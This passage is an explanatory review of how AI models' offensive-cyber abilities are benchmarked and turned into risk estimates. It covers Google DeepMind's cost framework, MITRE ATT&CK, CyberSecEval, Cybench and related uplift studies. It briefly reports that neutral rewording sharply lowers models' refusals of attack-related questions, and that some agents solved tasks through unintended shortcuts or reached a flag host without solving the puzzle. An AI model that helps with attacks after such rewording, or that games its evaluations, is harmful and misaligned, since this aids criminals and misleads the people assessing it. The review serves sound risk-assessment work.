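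The number of stages is partly a matter of taste. Technology Decisions' *Updated kill chain model could help improve cybersecurity* (2019) describes a loop with just three, proposed that year by the security company Carbon Black. In principle the number doesn't affect a risk estimate, because the conditional probabilities multiply to the same overall probability however finely an analyst divides the attack. In practice, errors in the conditional probabilities compound. An analyst who sets each one 10% too high overstates the overall probability by 33% with three stages, by 95% with seven, and by a factor of more than five with 18. Extra stages are therefore worth adding only if the analyst has data for them.

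### What each phase costs an attacker

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, returned to the original seven phases and examined the resources an attacker needs for each one. They were dissatisfied with the tests that AI companies then used. For example, a model's high score on puzzles in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) doesn't help a hospital decide which defences to buy.

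The researchers' argument is economic. Some parts of an attack have always been slow or required rare skills, which kept complex attacks out of reach for most criminals. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. The researchers see the main danger of advanced AI as that it could reduce the time and skill these parts require. Google DeepMind would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, which the researchers compare to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. The work has four stages.

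The first is to fill the basket. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected and which involved actors from over 20 countries. People had asked for help with researching known software flaws, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding the sensitive documents in a large pile of stolen ones. The team also used incident data from Google and from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, along with a public list of major attacks. They then chose attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The result was seven categories:

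- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants harmful code in a web page that others visit

The seven categories overlap. Phishing is a way to get into a system, malware is a tool, and a zero-day is a kind of flaw, so one attack can involve all three. The researchers' examples include a ransomware attack under phishing and another under malware. This overlap is acceptable for choosing tests, but adding up the harm from the seven categories would count some attacks twice. The 12,000 attempts come from people who used Google's Gemini models and whom Google recognised as members of known hacking groups, so they may not represent ordinary criminals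 or groups that use other models.

In the second stage the researchers looked for bottlenecks. They drew up candidates from Mandiant's reconstructions of attacks, then surveyed ten of Google's offensive security specialists. The survey covered 13 attacks since 2010 with exceptionally high impact, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, the NotPetya malware of 2017, the data theft from the credit bureau Equifax, and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each specialist estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase of two of these attacks without AI. A second specialist then reviewed or commented on each estimate.

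The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total cost:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
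| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much AI can save attackers. If a model did all the weaponization for free in an attack whose costs matched the averages, the attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were also free, the attacker could afford 2.2 times as many. Making installation free would save very little. AI would have to help with nearly every phase to bring the total cost close to zero.

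The ranking may not be reliable, because it comes from ten people at one company and a single case can change it considerably. Without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign in which hackers hid malicious code in a software update, the average cost of the last phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share from 17.6% to 11%. Weaponization stays well ahead with or without that case.

The survey's choice of attacks is the more serious limit. The builders of Stuxnet had to create their own tools, while the person who attacks the wholesaler rents them and puts little effort into weaponization. In ordinary ransomware attacks, most of the effort might go into finding victims, getting in or negotiating, and the survey would not show this.

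The most expensive step in an attack is not necessarily the one most likely to fail. A phishing message costs almost nothing to send and usually fails. The specialists estimated the cost of a successful attack, so their figures may include some repeated attempts, but a step that is cheap to repeat still looks unimportant in a table of costs. In the risk formula, AI could add the most risk at that same step.

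### How the Gemini models did

The third stage is to test models on the bottlenecks. The framework calls for realistic settings and for measures of time, success, required skill and how easily the model can repeat the work on many targets. In practice, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden string. The tasks came from the unpublished library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the answers are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Some tasks required finding and exploiting a flaw in one machine, others required avoiding detection, and others simulated a small network. Two were trivial checks, eight were easy, 28 were medium and 12 were hard.

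The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, so the results are now history. It could issue up to 30 commands for each task. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the medium tasks and one of the hard ones. The researchers grouped the results by four skills, each of which matters at one or more of the seven phases:

- staying hidden (operational security): 40%
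- developing malware: 30%
- gathering information: 11%
- exploiting vulnerabilities: 6%

These percentages are imprecise because they seem to come from small numbers of tasks. They fit 6 of 15 tasks solved, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, or 11 of 50 in total. If so, the two lowest scores each depend on a single solved task. The model often failed because it made small errors in commands, or because it fell back on generic approaches and repeated slight variations of something that wasn't working. It did better at staying hidden, possibly because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of exact commands.

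*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) stresses that existing tests often neglected evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access), although AI could be particularly useful there. But the paper connects these skills mainly with installation and command and control, which together make up less than 10% of an average attack's cost in the survey. The model was therefore strongest where it could save attackers the least money. Evasion may still matter because undetected attackers are more likely to succeed, but a cost calculation largely leaves out that benefit, which belongs in the probability of success.

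The fourth stage is meant to combine the results into a "cost differential score", a measure of how much a model lowers the cost of the attacks in the basket. The paper presents a heatmap of possible savings by attack type and phase, based on the test results, but reports no measured savings in days or dollars. The researchers judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash would not give attackers any breakthrough ability, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and at a larger scale.

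Google continued to use the method in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), which focuses on the 12 hard tasks in a set of 50. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of these tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts that made the tasks only slightly easier. Both generations crossed Google's alert threshold, a warning level below the one at which the company expects a risk of severe harm.

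The number of hard tasks solved rose from one to 11 in about eight months, but the tests had changed. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, and a program prompted it to plan and revise its plans. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200. Whether a one-in-50 success rate is good enough for a criminal depends on what each attempt costs and whether the failed attempts are detected.

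Since nearly all the old tasks had been solved, Google had commissioned 13 harder ones in which a model must complete several stages in a row, such as surveying a network, exploiting a flaw, exploring further and exploiting a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, which was Google's main reason for concluding that the model was below the critical level. Each task probably contained a bottleneck, something that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong so often that it had little chance of completing the whole task. Bad luck across the stages can't easily explain the result. A model that passed each of four stages half the time would complete about 6% of its attempts, so even with the minimum of ten attempts per task, it would almost certainly have solved at least one of the 13.

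Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, says on its *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* page that the model card reports stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro's, again above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

### Cheaper attacks and total harm

Defenders can conveniently assess both attacks and defences by the resources an attacker needs, without knowing how many criminals exist or how much they steal. If a model greatly reduces the resources needed for reconnaissance, a company can look for defences that raise them again and compare these by the extra work they cause an attacker who has AI. Security teams that rehearse attacks on their own employer can concentrate on the techniques that AI has made easier.

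Others in the industry want similar measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, advises its members to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help attackers most. A company that sells AI-run security testing told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, and that new ones should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but Google's experience with its 12 hard tasks is consistent with it.

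The approach doesn't estimate total harm. It doesn't include the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the loss per victim, and a fall in cost can't substitute for these figures because the same saving could have very different effects on the number of attacks. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and AI lowers this to $64,000. If the attack brings in $80,000 on average, it used to lose money and now makes a profit, so many new criminals might take it up. If it brings in $1 million, the profit rises from $900,000 to $936,000, and hardly anyone will change their plans.

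Money may also be the wrong unit for some attackers. In the survey, five of the seven phases cost less than $50,000 on average, which would not deter a government. The estimates also assume a security expert good enough to work at Google, whom most criminals could not hire at any salary. If a model gives a beginner the same skill, the survey's method would capture only the saved wages, not the fact that the beginner can now attempt an attack they could not otherwise have attempted. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise this kind of uplift and propose measuring how much expertise a task still requires with AI, but solve rates on 50 puzzles don't measure this.

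Google defines its critical level for cyberattacks in terms of additional expected harm, but its tests measure a model's skills, which it treats as a proxy for how much the model would save an attacker. Specialists have to judge how much harm those savings would lead to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes attempts to estimate harm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though it acknowledges that data are lacking there, while its cyber modelling covers only the cost of attacks. The report evaluates safeguards separately, since a model that refuses to help saves an attacker nothing. This includes testing how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

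An inflation measure based on a fixed basket of goods understates how much people save when one product becomes cheaper, because they buy more of that product. A fixed basket of attacks has the same problem. If AI halves the cost of phishing and doesn't change the cost of SQL injection, a basket with equal spending on both becomes 25% cheaper, but a criminal who can use either will switch to phishing and save up to half. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to update the basket from reports of real misuse, but those reports arrive only after the attackers have switched.

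## MITRE ATT&amp;CK and the tests written from it

Google's researchers divided attacks into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of what attackers do in real intrusions, divides them into hundreds of methods. Many tests of AI models draw on this catalogue.

ATT&CK began as an aid for exercises. From 2010, MITRE's researchers used part of the organisation's own network to practise detecting intruders who were assumed to be already inside. To measure their progress, they needed a list of what real intruders do, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK*. The first version, from 2013, dealt mainly with what happens on Windows computers after a break-in. Lockheed Martin's researchers wanted to catch attackers before that point, which probably explains why their Cyber Kill Chain has the least detail where ATT&CK has the most.

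### How the catalogue works

The basic unit of ATT&CK is the technique, a specific method such as sending a phishing message. Techniques belong to tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack. Strom and colleagues call the tactic the "why" and the technique the "how". For example, the tactic Credential Access is the goal of obtaining login details, and one of its techniques is copying the passwords that an operating system stores. Sub-techniques, which MITRE added in 2020, are narrower versions of a technique, such as copying passwords from one particular place where the system keeps them. A procedure is what a particular group did in practice, including the tools it used, and can combine several techniques.

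A technique can serve several tactics. An attacker who schedules a program to run every morning may do it to keep access to the computer, to gain higher privileges, or both. Each technique's entry lists groups and malware that have used it and gives advice on detecting and preventing it.

Studies from 2025 and early 2026 used versions with 14 tactics for company networks. (MITRE has separate lists for mobile phones and industrial control systems.) The security company Palo Alto Networks lists the 14 in this order:

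| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Obtain tools, accounts and servers |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep access |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher rights |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid or disable defences |
| Credential Access | Steal login details |
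| Discovery | Learn about the network from inside |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other computers |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised computers |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

MITRE has revised the list since its first public version, in May 2015, which had nine tactics and 96 techniques. In October 2020, it added the two preparatory tactics at the top by merging in a separate catalogue. The biggest recent change, in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, splits Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Disguising malware as an ordinary file falls under Stealth, and switching off the antivirus program falls under Defense Impairment. The security company Cymulate sees the split as a reason to test whether protective software can withstand a direct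 attack, as well as whether it raises an alarm.

The current version of ATT&CK, from 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Two years earlier, MITRE's *Updates* (2024) listed 14 tactics, 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques. The new version adds techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

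MITRE's similarly named ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks *on* AI systems. It would include a criminal tricking the kitchen wholesaler's customer-service chatbot into revealing other people's orders, whereas using a chatbot to write malware and attacking the wholesaler with it belongs in ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, started its rehearsals of attacks on AI systems with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its owner.

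### One attack, coded twice

Suppose a second criminal goes after the wholesaler, this time to divert a payment and without using any malware. An analyst could code the attack as follows, using the version of ATT&CK with 14 tactics:

| What the attacker does | Kill Chain phase | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique and sub-technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an employee's leaked password | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Identity Information: Credentials |
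| Logs in to the employee's email | Exploitation, at a stretch | Initial Access | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts |
| Reads messages about an unpaid invoice | Actions on objectives | Collection | Email Collection: Remote Email Collection |
| Sets a rule that hides the supplier's emails | Actions on objectives | Defense Evasion | Hide Artifacts: Email Hiding Rules |
| Sends the bookkeeper "new" bank details from the employee's account | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Internal Spearphishing |
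| Receives the payment | Actions on objectives | Impact | Financial Theft |

The six steps leave four of the Kill Chain's seven phases empty, and four of them fall into the last phase, "actions on objectives". In ATT&CK, each step has a different tactic. This extra detail could help the wholesaler choose defences that the label "actions on objectives" is too broad to suggest, such as setting an alert for new email rules or phoning any supplier whose bank details seem to have changed.

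The Kill Chain has the advantage of describing a sequence, which is why *Adversary Models*, a Portland State University course page, treats it and ATT&CK as complementary.

### What the catalogue leaves out

MITRE displays ATT&CK as a matrix with tactics as columns, but attackers don't have to follow them from left to right. In the invoice fraud, Collection comes before Defense Evasion, although the Collection column is further to the right. The matrix doesn't record the order of events, so anyone who needs it has to add it, for example with Attack Flow, a tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that connects the evidence from an incident into a sequence.

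The entries contain no probabilities either. They record that a group has used a technique, but not how often the group tried it and failed. Counts from incident reports are a poor substitute, since a technique might appear often because it usually works, because attackers try it constantly or because it leaves obvious traces. Modellers can use ATT&CK to structure a risk calculation, as SaferAI did, but they have to get the numbers elsewhere.

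The catalogue also does not rate techniques by difficulty or severity. Looking up a computer's network settings, which technicians do all the time, counts as one technique, and so does encrypting a company's files. In a 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues cite the network settings lookup as an example of something that hardly deserves an alarm.

ATT&CK mostly lacks methods that nobody has reported. It relies largely on public reports about advanced hacking groups, supplemented by the work of security researchers, so it probably underrepresents ordinary criminals. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. If an AI model invents a new method, the catalogue will usually include that method only after someone has noticed it and written about it.

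### Why more techniques don't mean more danger

Companies often colour in the matrix to show which techniques they can detect. Someone testing an AI model can do the same for the techniques the model can help with, but a model with more coloured squares is not necessarily more dangerous.

But the techniques under one tactic are often alternatives. An attacker who already has a reliable way to keep access gains little from learning 20 others, whereas an attacker with no way into the network cannot carry out the rest of the attack. In the invented ransomware example, a model that made both copying the data and encrypting the files certain to succeed would raise the expected harm by 32%. A model that could help with only one technique, but doubled the attacker's chance of getting into the network, would raise it by 100%.

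A coloured square is also vague. Attackers can carry out most techniques in many ways, and nobody can list them all in advance, so the square may mean only that the model managed one of them. Strom and colleagues warn defenders that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that covering all of it is unrealistic. The number of tactics also depends on the edition of ATT&CK, since hiding files and switching off the antivirus program counted as one tactic in March 2026 but as two in May.

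*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the number of ATT&CK techniques used with the risk score for 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The two correlated only weakly (r = 0.27), with the number of techniques accounting for about 7% of the variation in risk score. The account behind an espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because an AI agent had linked the steps together, for which ATT&CK had no code at the time. Anthropic devised the risk score, which depends partly on Claude's judgement of each attacker's skill, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. The espionage case is better evidence because the attackers broke into government and infrastructure targets.

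### Knowing, agreeing and doing

Test designers have to specify whether they are measuring knowledge, willingness or ability, because a model may know how a technique works but refuse to help with it, or agree to help but supply code that doesn't run. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's evaluation of its own model, distinguishes the breadth of the model's security knowledge from its willingness to apply that knowledge in real attacks. It measures theoretical knowledge with sets of questions and practical skill with 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

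The MITRE test in CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests from Meta, measures whether models will help with cyberattacks. People wrote short malicious intentions inspired by ATT&CK, and a Llama model expanded them into openly malicious requests for working code. In early 2025, on a sample of 100 of these requests, GPT-4 complied with 45%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 60%. These rates don't measure whether the code would have worked. A later edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), comes closer to measuring uplift because it includes a study of whether a Llama 3 chatbot makes novice and experienced attackers faster or more skilled.

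MITRE researchers wrote the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), a set of multiple-choice questions about attack methods. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) report in *OCCULT* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was the first to answer more than 90% correctly. The trade site GBHackers gives DeepSeek-R1's score as 91.8% on a set of 183 questions. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, a shorter set has 30 questions on 44 ATT&CK techniques, with details that vary so that a model can't just recite memorised answers.

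TACTL tests knowledge through written questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored so high in February 2025 that the test was already close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best models. In OCCULT, Kouremetis and colleagues also tested ability by having models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a network under attack. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better in the simulation than earlier models.

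Another group of tests comes from threat intelligence, the work of analysing attackers and their methods. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) includes 2,500 multiple-choice questions, more than 1,500 of them drawn from MITRE's pages. GPT-4o drafted most of the questions and people checked them. Some test only memory. For example, a sample question on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page asks for a technique's ID number. The best of the five models tested, GPT-4, got 71% right. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if GPT-4 guessed whenever it couldn't answer, it could answer about 61% of the questions without guessing.

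In one of CTIBench's practical tasks, the model reads a description of a piece of malware and lists the ATT&CK techniques involved. GPT-4 scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong techniques, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.31. In another task, the model identifies the group behind an attack from a report with the names removed. GPT-4 was right about 26 of 50 reports and gave a plausible answer for another 17. Strom and colleagues advise against identifying groups by their techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. Some of the misses may therefore reflect a lack of evidence in the reports.

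CTIBench measures knowledge and analysis, which help defenders at least as much as attackers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A high score isn't very good evidence that the model is useful for defensive work either. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows the routine of real analysts, who sort incoming articles, search for more information and draft a report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from *CyberThreat-Eval* that scores on structured questions don't predict how well a model does this open-ended work.

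The gap between knowledge and ability is even clearer in a test of threat hunting, which means searching a network's records for signs of an intruder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses 106 real attack procedures covering 86 sub-techniques and hides the traces of each among 75,000 to 135,000 log entries. The model has to find the exact times of the malicious events. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of 11 leading models passed, although models give polished explanations of the techniques involved. The pass mark was demanding, since a model had to find more than half of the malicious events for every tactic. Because the task is defensive, the results don't measure how well models can carry out attacks.

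### A hundred ordinary questions

The compliance figures for CyberSecEval's requests come from a study that used them only for comparison. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that the field was measuring the wrong things. Both worked at Cisco, and Lukošiūtė later co-wrote GovAI's $500 billion estimate of cybercrime damage.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 narrow technical questions based on ATT&CK techniques to test the kind of help that attackers were known to get from chatbots, such as an explanation of an error or a short script. Existing tests either examined agents working on their own or used requests that no competent attacker would make, such as one for step-by-step instructions on making money with ransomware. Each of the 100 questions had two versions, an "intent" that revealed the malicious purpose and a neutrally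 worded "prompt". In one example, the intent asks for help with code that smuggles a file onto a victim's computer, while the prompt shows the same code and asks why it isn't saving the file.

They counted a reply as compliant if the model didn't refuse. To check whether replies to the prompts were correct, a program looked for certain expected words or ran the model's script in an isolated environment. They ran each test five times. For comparison, they measured compliance on the sample from CyberSecEval and on 40 blunt requests from another test, HarmBench:

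| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval sample | Complied: intents | Complied: prompts | Correct: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Wording strongly affected refusals. Claude refused 92% of HarmBench's requests but only 7% of the neutral prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because many of the questions are legitimate. A person who wants to wipe a disk beyond recovery may be covering up a crime or selling an old laptop. Claude's 93% compliance rate on the neutral prompts therefore doesn't mean that its safeguards failed 93% of the time.

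The accuracy figures are rough. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give margins of one to four percentage points, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same prompts. With 100 prompts, the choice of questions alone could move a score of 55% by about ten points in either direction. The test therefore can't show whether Claude or GPT-4 is more accurate, though Gemini seems to have done worse.

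The choice of tactics is a bigger limitation. Defense Evasion appears in 23 prompts and Persistence in 18, but no prompt covers Initial Access or Lateral Movement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose techniques that allowed a program to mark the answers, and questions about initial access usually depend on the target. The test therefore omits initial access, which is the bottleneck in the hypothetical ransomware attack.

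### From test scores to risk

The paper's larger argument is that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides one part of the frequency estimate, which is whether the model can do the task. Whether criminals will use the model depends on what it saves them, whether it lets them attack more victims at once, how much skill it requires and whether it helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

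Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of how well a model writes don't measure how useful it is to those scammers.

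The inference is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The number of attacks would also stay steady if AI-written emails replaced human-written ones and fooled more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention another possibility, that criminals were slow to adopt the tools.

They applied their framework to the chatbot assistant and judged the risk moderate. The assistant saves an attacker some time and speeds up learning, but it doesn't enable attacks on a much larger scale or let a complete novice carry one out. They reached this judgement by reasoning, without numbers for attackers, attempts or losses, so another analyst could use the same framework and reach a different one. They recommend that others measure a baseline, such as how many of the questions a search engine would have answered, but they didn't measure one themselves.

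Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that broad testing might serve as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will find useful. They accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Both points seem right. A broad set of tests that take little effort to run can show where to look, as long as nobody treats the scores as estimates of harm.

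Later experiments at first supported the cautious verdict. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half of its participants access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared them with a group that had none. The uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

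In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had written earlier that agents still took immense skill to set up, and that more attackers might adopt them if this changed. Of the 832 banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so misuse of a plain chatbot was no longer typical.

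A test made of separate questions can easily miss such a shift, because a model may answer each question only slightly better than the previous model did and yet be far better at completing a long series of steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* makes a similar criticism of tests made of isolated tasks. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, supplied the puzzles that Google used to test Gemini, and now also builds scenarios in which each step depends on the ones before it.

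## Cybench and the study that turned its scores into probabilities

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In March 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to turn its scores into probabilities by asking cybersecurity specialists how much a model that could solve the tasks would help a criminal group develop malware.

### Forty puzzles from hacking competitions

In capture-the-flag competitions, teams of people race to solve such puzzles and find the hidden string, or flag. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University took puzzles from four competitions for professionals held between 2022 and 2024, whereas earlier public collections came from contests for school and university students. The researchers wanted recent puzzles because a model may have seen older ones, and their solutions, in its training data.

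Sixteen of the tasks are about cryptography, eight about web security, six about reverse engineering and four about forensics (here, recovering hidden information from files or network traffic). Two involve exploiting a flaw to take control of a program or computer, and four are miscellaneous. This mix probably reflects what competition organisers like to set more than what criminals do. The wholesaler's attacker, for example, needs to encrypt files but never has to break anyone else's encryption.

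The model works as an agent on an isolated Linux computer with the usual hacking tools. It receives a short description and some files, and in the 2024 experiments it had up to 15 rounds to find the flag. In one puzzle, a website requires a password and three one-time codes. One of the files contains the password, and the program that checks the codes has a bug. The model has to find both weaknesses and use them together.

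Marking only the flag gives no credit to a model that gets halfway. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the login details. They report three scores:

- **Unguided:** the share of flags a model finds without seeing the questions.
- **Subtask-guided:** the share of flags it finds when it works through the questions in order.
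- **Subtask:** the average share of the questions it answers correctly.

GPT-4o answered four of the five questions about the website correctly, including the last one, which asks for the flag. That run counted as a full success on the guided score and received 80% on the subtask score.

### The fastest team's time

Competition organisers usually set a puzzle's points in advance, based on their guess about its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues instead measured difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

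This is more objective than a guess, but some of the times are rough. The largest competition did not publish first solve times, so the researchers took the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every puzzle, which leaves out any team that solved one puzzle sooner but did not solve another. For one puzzle from a Hong Kong competition, they knew only that ten teams had solved it by the 32nd minute, so they recorded 32 minutes. The clock also generally starts when the organisers release a puzzle, even if a team spends the first hour on a different one.

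First solve times also depend on who took part. The largest competition had 4,493 teams and the Hong Kong one had a little over 500. Among nine times as many teams, one will probably solve the same puzzle sooner. Each time comes from the fastest of many practised teams, so a typical security specialist working alone would need longer. Anthropic rates its own cyber challenges by a rough estimate of how long one person would take, and warns that this differs from a first solve time.

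Despite these flaws, first solve time predicted what the models of 2024 could do. Without guidance, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Of the tasks with first solve times of 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. When the researchers gave harder tasks more weight, using the logarithm of the first solve time, its score dropped to 8.4%, because it had solved only easy tasks.

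### From 17.5% to 100%

The software around a model affects its score too. Zhang and colleagues gave two models three attempts at each task and an interactive terminal, which lets an agent keep a program running and type into it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 10%, down from 17.5% with three attempts and the simpler set-up, partly because it often left out the newline character that makes the terminal run a command.

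In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a test, run with their own software, of five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Murray and colleagues, all five could reliably solve at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. GPT-4o had solved five tasks in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. A low score can therefore mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

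Newer models then improved quickly. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues, from Anthropic's reports on its own models and from TakeoverBench, a website that collects benchmark scores relevant to scenarios of AI takeover:

| Model | Released | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | TakeoverBench |
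| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | Anthropic |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, TakeoverBench lists Sonnet 4.5 at only 55%. Anthropic averages its scores over repeated attempts and left out a few tasks that it could not run, three for Opus 4.6 and five for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved each of the remaining 35 tasks in all ten attempts.

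Some of the scores were also wrong. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its grading had marked some correct answers as failures. The corrected scores are 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Errors can also make scores too high. During the original experiments, an agent got into the computer that held the flag without solving the puzzle, and Zhang and colleagues had to separate that computer from the agent's.

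Cybench is therefore saturated for the leading models. Anthropic said so in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 solved every task at least once in 30 attempts, and two months later it called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most advanced models. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't include Cybench in its cyber capability tests, and neither does its September *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions. Cybench may still be useful for weaker models, such as those small enough for a criminal to run on a home computer.

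### What a full score says about risk

A risk modeller might use Cybench as a key risk indicator, a measurement used to estimate a quantity in the risk model, such as the chance that an attacker's malware works. Suppose the modeller decides that a full score corresponds to a 58% chance. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and every stronger AI model after them then get the same 58%. The indicator can still show that an AI model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond that level it is.

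Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score almost the same on Cybench, but Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting real flaws in the Firefox browser. Saturation also confused people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that scores on many of the benchmarks they first used were close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

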